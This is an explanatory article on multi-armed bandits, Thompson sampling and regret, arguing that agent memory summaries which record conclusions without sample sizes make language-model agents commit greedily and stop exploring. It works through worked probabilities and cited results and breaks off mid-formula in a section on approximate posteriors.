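# How summaries that record conclusions without their uncertainty make AI agents stop exploring

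## How an agent learns by trial, and what a summary replaces

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as calling a search tool or running a piece of code, reads the result, and chooses again. The record of these steps keeps growing, so developers often have the model write a short summary and then drop the record. The summary may keep a conclusion ("the second search tool works better") but lose the evidence behind it, which may have been two hundred searches or only two. The amount of evidence matters when the agent has to decide whether to try the first tool again. The simplest problem in which it matters is the multi-armed bandit, which statisticians have studied since the 1930s.

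### The bandit problem and regret

The name "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with different, unknown odds and can learn them only by playing. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) starts with the simplest version, the Bernoulli bandit. The agent has $K$ options, called arms. Each time it chooses arm $k$, it receives a reward of 1 with probability $\theta_k$ and 0 otherwise. The probabilities $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$ are fixed and unknown to the agent. The arms might be banner advertisements, with a click as the reward, or the tools available to a software agent.

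In each round, the agent sees only the reward of the arm it chose. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave this problem to language models in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, and they identify the missing feedback as the reason exploration is necessary. If an agent stops choosing an arm after a few unlucky trials, it will never correct its low estimate of that arm, because only more trials of the arm could do so.

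The usual measure of performance is regret, the reward lost in total by not having chosen the best arm every time. Write $\theta^*$ for the highest of the success probabilities and $x_t$ for the arm chosen in round $t$. The regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\theta^* - \theta_{x_t}\right).$$

The main test problem in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' paper has five arms, one with a success probability of 0.6 and four with 0.4. Each choice of a wrong arm adds 0.2 to the regret, so an agent stuck on one loses 20 units of reward per hundred rounds.

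That is linear regret. The total grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the average loss per round, $R(T)/T$, never goes to zero. Regret is sublinear if the average loss does go to zero. If regret grows like the square root of $T$, a run a hundred times as long has only ten times the regret. Some regret is unavoidable, since an agent can't find the best arm without trying the others, so a rule is judged by whether its average loss goes to zero. Analysts usually use expected regret, which is an average over many runs, so an agent that gets stuck permanently in one run out of ten has linear regret even if it does perfectly in the other nine.

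### What the agent needs to remember

Suppose the agent has tried one arm $n$ times and seen $s$ successes. What should it conclude about the arm's success probability $\theta$? The Bayesian answer starts from a prior, a probability distribution that represents what the agent assumes before any data. The uniform prior treats every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For a given $\theta$, the probability of one particular sequence with $s$ successes and $n-s$ failures is $\theta^s(1-\theta)^{n-s}$. Multiplying the prior by this expression, and scaling the result so that the total probability is 1, gives the posterior, the distribution over $\theta$ once the data have been taken into account:

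$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto \theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{n-s}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \theta \sim \mathrm{Beta}(s+1,\; n-s+1).$$

The beta distribution is a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. This one has mean $m = (s+1)/(n+2)$ and variance $m(1-m)/(n+3)$. As $n$ grows, the mean settles near the observed success rate and the width shrinks roughly as one over the square root of $n$. Updating the curve only requires adding one to its first parameter after a success or to its second after a failure.

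Two histories with the same $s$ and the same $n$ lead to the same posterior, because the formula does not include the order of the successes and failures. Statisticians call the pair $(s, n)$ a sufficient statistic because it yields the same posterior as the full data. This holds even though the agent chose when to pull the arm. Those choices depended on results it had already seen and not on the hidden $\theta$, so they cancel out of the calculation. However, $\theta$ must stay fixed. If the arm's quality drifted over time, recent results would count for more than old ones, and the two totals would no longer be enough.

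The agent needs both counts. Three successes in five tries and 600 in 1,000 give the same success rate, 0.6, but the first posterior is about eleven times as wide as the second. An agent that keeps only the rate cannot update it correctly, because the next result should have a weight of $1/(n+1)$ and the agent no longer has $n$, the number of tries so far. For more complicated tasks, *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) cites a classical result from control theory in which the posterior has the same role as the two counts here.

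### Greedy choice and posterior sampling

A posterior is not yet a decision. Russo and colleagues set two rules side by side, and the rules differ in a single step.

Under greedy choice the agent computes one estimate for each arm, the posterior mean, and chooses the arm with the highest. It observes the reward, updates the counts of that arm, and repeats. (Krishnamurthy and colleagues use the plain average reward, after one trial of every arm, which comes to nearly the same thing once there are more than a few results.)

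In posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling after the statistician who proposed it in 1933, the agent draws one random value from each arm's posterior and chooses the arm with the highest draw. Everything else stays as before. The algorithm in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) stores only two counters per arm, one for successes and one for failures, both starting at zero.

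An example from Russo and colleagues makes the contrast concrete. An agent has tried arms 1 and 2 a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and arm 3 five times, with two. Greedy choice selects arm 1 and will probably go on selecting it forever, since after a thousand trials a few more results hardly move its mean. That is reasonable as far as arm 2 is concerned. Arm 3 is another matter, because five trials leave open that it is the best of the three. Posterior sampling selects the arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. (Russo and colleagues print the posterior of arm 3 as Beta(4, 6), but 0.18 is the figure for the two successes in five tries that they describe, which give Beta(3, 4).)

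With these random draws, the agent explores less as evidence accumulates, because its chance of choosing an arm equals the probability, given the data so far, that the arm is the best. A wide posterior sometimes yields a high draw, so the agent occasionally chooses an arm with few trials even if its mean is low. Each such choice adds a result and narrows the posterior. If arm 3 went on succeeding at its rate of 40 percent until it had 20 successes in 50 tries, the probability of selecting it would fall from 0.18 to about 0.003. If it turned out to be better than arm 1, its draws would be the highest more and more often, and the agent would shift to choosing it. The width of the posteriors determines how much the agent explores, so nobody has to set a schedule. In simulations by Russo and colleagues, the loss per round fell toward zero over time under posterior sampling but not under greedy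 choice.

The procedure also works for tasks with many steps. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) describes a version in which the agent draws one complete hypothesis about its environment at the start of an attempt, acts as if it were true until the attempt ends, and only then updates its beliefs.

### Why agents summarise

A bandit algorithm can keep just two counters per arm because its designer knows in advance what the data will look like. A language-model agent has to handle more varied data, such as error messages, web pages and half-finished plans. In ordinary use, the agent does not learn by changing the model's parameters, so whatever it learns during a task has to be in the text that the model reads at the next step.

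That text has a maximum length, the context window, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Cost becomes a problem well before the window is full. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the model rereads everything at every step, it will have processed about 20 million tokens by step 200. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that prompts with the raw history were particularly expensive in their experiments because providers bill per token. Long inputs also reduce quality. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in its guidance for engineers that models have a finite "attention budget" and may gradually become less precise at finding information and reasoning across distant passages as inputs get longer.

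Summaries relieve all of this, though how much depends on the model. Lidayan and colleagues had three models keep a running summary instead of the full history in five kinds of task, including word puzzles and customer-service diagnosis. By step 20, the summaries averaged 21 percent of the length of the full history for DeepSeek V3, 27 percent for DeepSeek R1 and 52 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In some of the games, Gemini copied every answer to its questions word for word, which saves no space.

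*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential design, went further and kept only lessons. A language model called the actor attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model reads the attempt and the score and writes a short text on what went wrong. The actor reads that text before its next attempt. Because context windows were small in 2023, the memory usually held one to three of these texts.

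In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated household failed to examine a mug under a desk lamp. In its reflection, it noted that the lamp was on desk 1 and planned a new order of steps, and the next trial succeeded. With reflections like this in memory, the agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks. One observation is enough for this kind of lesson because the lamp will be on the same desk next time, but one success proves very little when a reward comes only with some probability. On a simulated shopping site, the agent showed no sign of improvement after four trials, and Shinn and colleagues concluded that Reflexion cannot solve tasks that require "a significant amount of diversity and exploration". They attributed this to the varied search queries the site requires, and did not test whether the form of the memory contributed.

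Current products do something similar for any long conversation. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a beta feature of the company's developer platform that can replace the older turns of a conversation with a summary written by Claude, either when the developer requests it or when the conversation reaches a set length. An earlier version of the documentation, *Compaction*, describes the automatic process. When the input passes a threshold (150,000 tokens by default), the model writes a summary, and the platform drops everything before the summary from later requests. The default instruction was to write down anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." It included nothing about how often something had been tried or how sure the model should be of a learning. Developers can replace the instruction, and they can also keep the most recent turns word for word.

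The evaluation software of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has a comparable default summary prompt, which lists task overview, current state, important discoveries, next steps and context to preserve. A model may well include sample sizes under "learnings" or "discoveries" without being told to, so we cannot tell what the summaries contain from the prompts alone. OpenAI also offers compaction, but it returns the compacted history in encrypted form, so developers cannot check the contents by reading it.

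### One history in three forms

Suppose an agent can send each query to either of two search tools, A and B, and counts a useful answer as a success. After six queries, it might receive its history in any of these forms at the next step.

| Form | Text the model reads |
|---|---|
| Raw log | Query 1: tool A, success. Query 2: tool B, failure. Query 3: tool A, success. Query 4: tool A, failure. Query 5: tool B, success. Query 6: tool A, success. |
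| Summary with counts | Tool A: 4 tries, average 0.75. Tool B: 2 tries, average 0.50. |
| Point-estimate summary | Tool A works better than tool B. |

The second form gives the number of plays and the average reward of each arm, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues used as their alternative to a raw list. Multiplying the two gives the number of successes, so the posteriors are the same as from the log, Beta(4, 2) for tool A and Beta(2, 2) for tool B. The log grows with every query, while the summary with counts stays at two short statements however long the agent runs.

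The third form is a point-estimate summary, which gives a conclusion or a single best value without sample size, spread or confidence. "Tool A succeeds 75 percent of the time, tool B 50 percent" would also be a point-estimate summary, even though it includes figures. After the six queries, the probability that tool B is better is 2/7, or about 29 percent, and posterior sampling would send the next query to B with that probability. If the agent had seen the same averages over 400 queries to A and 200 to B, the probability would be less than one in a million. The sentence in the last row of the table fits both cases equally well.

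## The case that a recorded conclusion turns sampling into greedy choice

The argument is that a summary leaves out the sample size, so the model that reads it treats the conclusion as certain. The resulting belief has no spread, so every random draw from it favours the same arm, and posterior sampling chooses exactly as greedy choice would. This does harm only when the evidence was weak, because an agent with strong evidence should have mostly stopped exploring anyway.

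### Seven trials and seventy

Suppose arm A has succeeded in 3 of 4 trials and arm B in 1 of 3. Under uniform priors the posteriors are Beta(4, 2) for A and Beta(2, 3) for B. Posterior sampling chooses B whenever B's draw is the higher one, and the probability of that is

$$P(\theta_B > \theta_A) = \int_0^1 12\,\theta(1-\theta)^2\,\left(5\theta^4 - 4\theta^5\right) d\theta = 12\left(\frac{5}{168} - \frac{4}{252}\right) = \frac{1}{6}.$$

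The factor $12\,\theta(1-\theta)^2$ is the density of B's posterior, and the bracket is the probability that A's draw falls below $\theta$. So B should get the next trial with probability one in six. This is reasonable even for an arm with one success, because a single different result would have put B at 2 of 3.

With ten times as much data, A has 30 successes in 40 trials and B has 10 in 30, so their averages are unchanged. The posterior means lie 0.39 apart, and the difference between the two draws has a standard deviation of about 0.11, so B's draw beats A's only when the difference is at least 3.7 standard deviations from its mean in B's favor. A normal approximation gives a rate of about once in 10,000 draws. The exact rate is about once in 3,900, because each beta curve has its longer tail on the side facing the other. At either rate, the agent will almost never choose B.

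"A works better than B" describes both histories. It would also describe a history of two trials, one success with A and one failure with B, for which the probability that B is better is again 1/6.

A model that reads only this sentence receives the same input after seven trials as after seventy, so it will choose B with the same probability in both cases. No single probability can be right for both, which means the omission causes an error however the model interprets the sentence. But the agent could explore too much after seventy trials instead of too little after seven, so the rest of the argument has to explain why the agent explores too little.

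### From the sentence to the choice

A reader who takes "A works better than B" as simply true rules out every pair of success probabilities in which B is at least as good as A. Draws from this belief can still vary a good deal. One might put A at 0.9 and B at 0.2, and another might put A at 0.5 and B at 0.4. But A is higher in every draw, so posterior sampling chooses A in every round. If the summary gives figures ("A succeeds 75 percent of the time, B 33 percent") and the reader takes them as exact, the belief shrinks to a single point and the choice is the same. The argument therefore requires only that the same arm be best in every draw, not that the belief shrink to a point.

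Such an agent behaves like a greedy one until something changes its belief, and it may be even more rigid. An ordinary greedy agent that still had the counts from the seven trials would switch to B if A failed five times in a row, because A's posterior mean would fall from 0.67 to 0.36, below B's 0.40. An agent that gave zero probability to "B is better" could not revise that belief, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability by the likelihood of the new data, and the result would always be zero. This total rigidity is the extreme case, since language models do not follow Bayes' rule exactly, and one that watched A fail five times might well drop the conclusion.

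According to *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), methods for compressing an agent's history assume that a shorter checkpoint can replace the history if it keeps the content relevant to the task. For a bandit, that holds only if the number of trials is treated as relevant content. Repeated summarising makes omissions more likely. In the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) describes a "summarization drift" in which each pass drops details that occur rarely. Du's example is an instruction never to call the production database directly, which may survive the first compression but tends to vanish by the third. Summaries can keep counts, however. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), summaries that tallied how often the model had set each variable to 0 or 1 were among those that did better than the full history.

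*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) explicitly states that a free-form summary reduces a distribution over possible states to one point estimate.

*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), a formal model of how a reasoner picks among strategies, has the clearest account of how a narrow posterior leads to greedy choice. Its agent has used one strategy fifty times with consistent success and another twice without success. A greedy rule never returns to the second strategy, but posterior sampling does, and only further trials narrow the posterior enough for expected value to decide the choice. The argument about summaries is that a sentence recording a conclusion can make the agent choose greedily without those trials.

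The same reasoning applies to tasks with many steps. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) presents posterior sampling as a template for agents that do such tasks. Arumugam and Griffiths built an agent of this kind from three language models. One samples a hypothesis, another acts on it, and a third updates a written record after each attempt. Arumugam and Griffiths ask for the record to include the agent's "residual uncertainty" as well as its knowledge. If it included only the knowledge, it would contain no alternatives for the first model to sample.

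Randomness in a model's wording can't replace the count missing from the summary. Language models choose their words partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature, which Arumugam and Griffiths set separately for each of the three models. A sampling model might therefore sometimes produce "B is better after all", even from a summary that states the opposite. This is a fair objection to the claim that every draw is the same. But with the same summary sentence and the same temperature, the model would produce that answer as often after seventy trials as after seven, whereas the right frequency falls from one choice in six to one in several thousand.

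The closest anyone comes to the whole chain is Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*. Their example is an agent that calls a program interface, "API X", and gets several timeouts. The interface may be down for good, or the provider may be limiting requests for a few minutes. The agent stores "API X failed", and the temporary explanation disappears from its memory. Liao and colleagues put this formally. For each attribute $c$ of the environment, such as the status of a tool, a reliable memory would hold a probability for every hypothesis $h$ about it. Existing systems typically store only one hypothesis, the most probable:

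$$\hat{h}_t(c) \in \operatorname{argmax}_{h}\; b_t^{(c)}(h),$$

where $b_t^{(c)}(h)$ is the probability of $h$ given everything up to time $t$. The agent then rarely does anything that would test the other hypotheses. What it does observe agrees with the stored conclusion and goes back into memory, so the conclusion gains support that it has not earned. Liao and colleagues call this "self-reinforcing error".

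The loop is weaker in a bandit, because if A's 3 successes in 4 trials were luck, further trials of A will show it. But those trials provide no information about B, so an estimate of B that is too low stays too low. The next summary will contain no new information about B either, because it is written from the old conclusion and a log of A's trials.

Liao and colleagues cover the point estimate, the discarded doubt and the end of exploration, and they add a feedback loop to the argument. Their argument does not use posterior sampling. Their agent follows an unspecified policy that becomes "less likely" to retry the interface. They conclude that the error persists, but they do not give a rate at which the losses add up. No single author appears to connect a missing sample size to greedy choice and greedy choice to regret, although each step has a respectable source.

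### A new reward without a sample size

Even if the summary gives averages, the agent can't update them correctly with later results, because the correct weight for a new reward, $1/(n+1)$, depends on the count $n$, which the summary omits. Suppose that in both of the earlier histories, A fails once more and B succeeds once more.

| Recorded average | Next result | New average if the record came from 7 trials | New average if it came from 70 |
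|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.75 | failure | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| B: 0.33 | success | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Two results cut A's lead from 0.42 to 0.10 after the short history, but only to 0.38 after the long one. One more failure of A would erase the lead after the short history and barely change it after the long one. An agent that has only "0.75" and "0.33" can't tell which history produced them.

The agent still has to give the new result some weight. With a weight of zero, the recorded average never changes. With a weight of one half, which is correct if the record came from a single trial, one failure lowers A's average from 0.75 to 0.375. A small fixed weight such as 0.1 avoids both extremes, but the average never settles. For an arm with a true success rate of 0.75, it keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.10, so it never becomes more precise than an average of 19 trials.

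The agent can re-estimate its uncertainty about any arm it keeps choosing. It can start a new count after the summary, and after a few hundred new trials of A, it hardly matters whether 4 or 40 came before. But if the agent has stopped choosing B, it never gets those new trials of B. Liao and colleagues make the same point about discarded hypotheses, which need new evidence to regain the support they once had because memory alone cannot restore it.

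A conclusion in words is even harder to revise gradually, because without a weight, either no new result changes it or any single result can overturn it. Liao and colleagues give the example of a system that corrects "API X failed" to "API X is operational". They observe that this replaces one certainty with another, and that the next temporary error flips it back.

### The guarantee at stake

Regret guarantees for language-model agents exist, and one of them shows what a collapsed belief would cost. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Reason for Future, Act for Now*, present an agent design that they call RAFA for short. At each step the agent uses its memory to estimate how the environment works, plans many steps ahead, carries out only the first action of the plan, stores the result and plans again. They measure Bayesian regret, which is regret averaged over the prior distribution of possible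 environments as well as over chance. For a version with posterior sampling, their Theorem 5.10 gives the bound

$$\mathfrak{R}(T) = \mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{L\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[H_0 - H_T]}}{1-\gamma}\,\sqrt{T} \;+\; \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\,T \;+\; \frac{L\,\mathbb{E}[H_0 - H_T]}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Here $L$ is a bound on the size of the values, $\gamma$ is the discount factor for future rewards, and $\epsilon$ is the planner's error. $H_t$ is the entropy of the posterior at step $t$, which measures how uncertain the agent still is about its environment, so $H_0 - H_T$ is how much it has learned. The middle term grows in proportion to $T$ for a fixed $\epsilon$, but only like $\sqrt{T}$ if the planner is accurate enough that $\epsilon$ is of the order of $1/\sqrt{T}$. In the linear special case Liu, Hu and colleagues work out, the amount learned grows only like the logarithm of $T$. Regret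 then grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$, so the average loss per step goes to zero.

The bound depends on Assumption 5.9 and on a regularity condition on the environment (Assumption 5.5). Assumption 5.9 is that some mechanism takes the memory and returns a model of the environment, with rewards and transition probabilities, such that the values computed from this model have the same distribution, given the memory, as the values in the real environment. This means the language model has to produce samples from the true posterior. An agent that takes "A works better than B" at face value doesn't do this. After the seven trials, B is the better arm with probability 1/6, but it is never better in the agent's samples. The theorem therefore doesn't apply and gives no reason to expect sublinear regret, though this doesn't prove that regret becomes linear.

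Liu, Hu and colleagues suggest that an agent use the bootstrap, a standard statistical method, to get samples that reflect its uncertainty. The agent draws records from its memory at random, with replacement, until it has a set as large as the original, and shows the model this set in place of the real one. When each arm's results are resampled separately from the raw log of the seven trials, B has the higher average about 11 times in 100. That is lower than the 1/6 of the exact posterior, and Liu, Hu and colleagues claim agreement only for large amounts of data, but it still gives B a chance of being chosen. The method needs individual records, because resampling a memory that holds a single sentence always returns that sentence.

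Their theory is about a memory that keeps everything. The algorithm's buffer holds every state, action, reward and next state, and the agent adopts a new plan when the entropy of the posterior has fallen by more than $\log 2$, or one bit, since it adopted the last one. The agent could not calculate this drop from a point-estimate summary either.

Greedy planning also has a guarantee in the same work, but only under an extra condition. The basic version of RAFA plans against the average of all environments that the memory leaves possible, without any sampling, and Theorem 5.7 gives it a bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ too. The theorem requires concentrability, which limits how large the agent's prediction errors may be along the path of the best policy compared with its errors along the path it actually takes. If the agent abandons arm B and B is the best arm, its predictions for A keep improving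 while those for B do not, so the ratio of the two errors grows without limit and the condition fails. Liu, Hu and colleagues remove the need for this condition in two ways. One is posterior sampling. The other adds a bonus to actions with a high expected information gain, which the agent also has to calculate from the posterior.

The experiments in the same work don't test any of this. They used tree search on the model's estimates and simple triggers for a new plan, such as an unexpected reward in an arithmetic puzzle or 20 consecutive failures in a simulated household. In the arithmetic puzzle, the agent did add written summaries of its mistakes to the buffer, and with GPT-4 it solved up to 93 percent of the problems. But a move that breaks a rule of arithmetic once will break it every time, so the agent can safely draw a lesson from one failure, which it can't do when rewards are noisy.

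As Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, the guarantee also holds only for stationary environments with random outcomes, and the model in RAFA works inside a fixed scheme of memory and planning. They tested models without such a scheme on problems where the losses could change arbitrarily over time. GPT-4's regret was sublinear in most of these problems but not in some simple cases.

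### What a careful reader would conclude

The weakest link is the claim that the model takes the conclusion as certain. A careful Bayesian who received "A works better than B" would not do that. The right question for such a reader is which histories could have led someone to write the sentence. The formula is in an appendix of Liu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. With $m$ for the summary, $h$ for a possible history and $\theta$ for the unknown quantities, it reads

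$$P(\theta \mid m) = \sum_h P(\theta \mid h)\, P(h \mid m).$$

The reader's belief after reading the summary is a mixture of the posteriors from every history that could have produced the summary, each weighted by how probable that history is given the text. To do posterior sampling from this mixture, the reader draws a history at random according to the weights, then draws $\theta$ from that history's posterior.

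Suppose the reader considers only the histories of seven and seventy trials, and thinks they are equally likely. The probability that B is better is then half of 1/6 plus half of a very small number, or about 1/12, so the reader keeps trying B. It would stop only if it were sure that nobody writes such a sentence after just a few trials.

If the true history had seventy trials, the careful reader is far less certain than someone with the full log. If it had seven, the careful reader is somewhat more certain, at 1/12 against 1/6. Summarising therefore does not make a careful reader less certain in every single case, only on average. Liu, Hao and colleagues derive the general result from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Since the summary comes from the history alone, it cannot contain more information about the hidden state than the history does:

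$$I(\theta; m) \le I(\theta; h).$$

The phrase "the summary collapses the belief" covers two kinds of loss. An agent loses information when different histories lead to the same text and it can no longer tell them apart. It loses uncertainty when its belief becomes narrower than the evidence justifies. Leaving out the sample size is enough to lose information. As a result, the careful reader would still choose B one time in twelve after seventy trials, when B almost certainly isn't worth choosing that often. This reader isn't stuck, because an agent gets stuck by losing uncertainty, which requires reading the sentence as if it couldn't have come from a short history.

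Liu, Hao and colleagues present the mixture formula as a consequence of the design, in which the agent acts on the summary and never sees the history again. They explicitly do not claim that the summary is a sufficient statistic. The formula does not describe how a language model reads the summary. Nothing in the design makes the model work out the weights $P(h \mid m)$, which would require some idea of how the summariser behaves after few trials and after many.

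Liu, Hao and colleagues train agents to write summaries that leave the model less uncertain. After each summary, they ask the model how far the task has progressed and what information is still missing, measure how spread out its word probabilities are as it answers, and reward a low spread. A summariser can earn this reward by keeping more of the evidence, but it could also do so by leaving out the doubt. To reduce that risk, they also reward success on the final task.

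One of their comparisons suggests the risk is real. On questions about long documents, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on final success averaged 78.9 percent. Adding the reward for a confident answer about progress and gaps raised this to 81.2 percent. When they instead rewarded confidence in the answer to the question itself, accuracy was 77.7 percent, 1.2 points below training on final success alone. They suspect this reward encouraged the model to become certain before the evidence was complete. The drop is small, and each question has one right answer somewhere in the text, so the result is at most a hint about what happens when rewards are noisy.

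An agent can also lose track of uncertainty while keeping all its evidence. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaliMem*, studied agents that search for the best way to select training data for a given model. Before each decision, their agent reads its full memory, which contains the evidence (every selection policy it has tried, with the score) and the claims it has drawn from that evidence. In a cell-type labelling task, the agent added class rebalancing, which evens out the number of examples per type, to a policy that already filtered the data by confidence. The score fell from 0.860 to 0.853. Both scores were recorded correctly, but the agent added the claim that rebalancing does not help. It did not try rebalancing again, although the trial had only shown that rebalancing failed in combination with that filter.

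The log was complete, so anyone who reread it could have seen how little evidence supported the claim. Li and colleagues attribute the end of the search in that direction to the claim, which the agent reads before every later choice. The argument depends on an agent taking a recorded claim at face value, and here the agent did so with a claim it had written itself. The case differs from the bandit in that the agent mainly overlooked the possibility that the result depended on the other settings, and more runs of the same combination would not have shown this. But each policy also required a full training run, and the agent had run this one only once, so it could not have known whether a drop of 0.007 was more than noise.

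## When early commitment makes regret grow in proportion to time

An agent that stops trying an arm loses reward only if that arm was the better one. In that case it loses the same amount in every later round, so the total loss grows with the length of the run. The probability of this mistake depends on how much evidence the agent had when it stopped, and for two arms we can calculate it exactly.

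### One unlucky trial

Suppose arm A succeeds with probability 0.4 and arm B with probability 0.6. The agent tries each arm once, then always chooses the arm with the higher average reward. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, A succeeds and B fails, so A's average is 1 and B's is 0. After $n$ trials of A, its average is still at least $1/n$, so the agent never tries B again and B's average stays at 0. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) call this the classic example of how greedy choice fails.

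In such a run the agent loses 0.2 in each of the remaining $T-2$ rounds, so its expected regret satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[R(T)] \;\ge\; 0.16 \times 0.2 \times (T-2) \;=\; 0.032\,(T-2).$$

At $T = 10{,}000$ this is about 320 on average. About 16 runs in 100 lose 2,000 each and many of the others lose very little, so a loss of 320 is not typical.

The true figure is higher, because the agent can also get stuck in other ways. Both arms fail on their first trial with probability 0.24. If the agent breaks ties at random, it then keeps choosing between them at random until one succeeds. The first to succeed is A with probability 0.4. B's average is still 0, so the agent never returns to it. This adds 0.096 and brings the probability of getting stuck to at least 0.256.

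An agent that compares posterior means under uniform priors does somewhat better. After one success for A and one failure for B, the means are 2/3 and 1/3, and a bad enough run can bring A's mean down to B's, as one success in four trials would. But A's true success rate is above 1/3, so with probability about 0.44 its mean never falls that far. The agent therefore gets stuck in at least 7 percent of runs instead of 16 percent, and regret still grows linearly, by at least 0.014 per round. After the same two results, posterior sampling would still try B one time in six.

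For comparison, Lai and Robbins established in 1985 how slowly regret can grow. Mazumdar, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms*, cite their rate, which is logarithmic in $T$, as the optimal one. For two arms with success probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, the benchmark is

$$\frac{0.2}{0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.6} + 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}}\;\ln T \;\approx\; 2.47 \ln T.$$

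The denominator is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how quickly results from an arm with success probability 0.4 rule out a probability of 0.6. At $T = 10{,}000$ the benchmark is about 23, while regret for greedy choice by averages is at least 320. At $T = 100{,}000$ the benchmark is about 28, while greedy regret is at least 3,200. The benchmark is asymptotic, so it describes growth over very long runs and is only a rough guide at any particular $T$.

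### A verdict after more trials

Most agents would try each arm more than once before writing a summary. Suppose the agent tries each arm $n$ times, records the one with more successes as better, and never revisits that conclusion. This happens when a model reads a point-estimate summary and treats it as certain.

The probability of a wrong verdict depends on the number of B's successes plus the number of A's failures. Each of the $2n$ trials adds one to this count with probability 0.6, so the count is binomial. The verdict is wrong if the count is below $n$, and the arms are tied if it is exactly $n$. In the table, the agent settles ties by a coin flip.

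| Trials per arm | Wrong verdict | Tie | Expected regret, 10,000 rounds | Expected regret, 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 48% | 800 | 80,000 |
| 10 | 13% | 12% | 373 | 37,200 |
| 100 | 0.17% | 0.10% | 24 | 452 |
| 300 | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% | 60 | 60 |

(A normal approximation puts the chance of a wrong verdict after 100 trials at 0.15 percent instead of 0.17 percent.) The first row is worse than the greedy agent's 320 because this agent never revises its choice, even when the arms were tied and it chose by coin flip.

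With ten trials per arm, the agent settles on the worse arm in nearly one run out of five, counting half of the ties as errors. A hundred trials per arm is about right for 10,000 rounds. Over a million rounds, though, the remaining error probability of about 0.2 percent adds more regret than the extra trials needed to make it negligible. For any fixed number of trials $n$, the probability of error is a constant above zero, so regret grows linearly with the number of rounds.

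So $n$ has to grow with $T$. Write $\Delta$ for the gap between the two success probabilities. For two arms at equal distances above and below 0.5, the probability of a wrong verdict or a tie is at most $(1-\Delta^2)^n$, which is less than $e^{-n\Delta^2}$. The trials themselves cost $\Delta n$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[R(T)] \;\le\; \Delta n + \Delta\, T e^{-n\Delta^2}.$$

With $n = \ln T/\Delta^2$, the second term is $\Delta$, so the regret is at most $\ln T/\Delta + \Delta$. For $\Delta = 0.2$ and $T = 10{,}000$, this gives 230 trials per arm and a regret of at most about 46. The bound is somewhat loose, which is why 100 trials do better in the table. If $n$ is only half of $\ln T/\Delta^2$, the second term grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$.

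The agent doesn't know $\Delta$, and detecting a gap one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many trials. When it writes a summary doesn't depend on $\Delta$ or on the number of trials needed. An automatic summary comes when the record reaches a set length, and by then an agent may have used one tool a hundred times and another twice.

If the summariser recorded a verdict only once there was enough evidence to rely on it for the remaining rounds, the summary could leave out the sample size. The agent could then safely take "A works better than B" literally.

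### What theorems say about an inaccurate posterior

A language model that reads a summary might be more confident than the evidence justifies without being certain. In *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) studied how much inaccuracy posterior sampling can tolerate. Their agent draws from an approximation $Q_t$ instead of the true posterior $\Pi_t$. They asked whether keeping the distance between the two below some constant $\epsilon$ in every round is enough for sublinear regret.

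It isn't, however small $\epsilon$ is, and the way it fails depends on how one measures the distance. They used the α-divergence, a family of measures with one adjustable parameter. For distributions with densities $p$ and $q$,

$$D_\alpha(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\left(1-\int q(x)\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)^{\alpha}dx\right).$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence from $P$ to $Q$, which is large when $Q$ leaves out something that is likely under $P$. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, it becomes the divergence in the other direction, which is large when $Q$ includes something that is nearly impossible under $P$. A small $\alpha$ therefore penalizes an approximation more for being too wide than for being too narrow, and a large $\alpha$ does the opposite.

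For every $\alpha$ above 0, Phan and colleagues construct an approximation that explores too much. In every round, it moves a little probability from the region where the correct arm is best to the region where the other arm is best. More data do not help, because the approximation distorts even a correct and nearly certain posterior. At $\alpha = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the agent can choose the wrong arm in about 9.5 percent of rounds forever. If the arms' mean rewards differ by 0.2, it loses about 190 units of reward over 10,000 rounds.

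The construction for $\alpha$ below 1 is closer to the problem with summaries. The approximation deletes the region where the best arm is best and rescales what remains. This is exactly the belief of a reader who takes "A works better than B" as true when B is in fact better. The agent chooses A every time, and its regret is $\Delta$ per round. At $\alpha = 0$ the distance from the true posterior is

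$$\ln\frac{1}{P(\text{A is better} \mid \text{data})},$$

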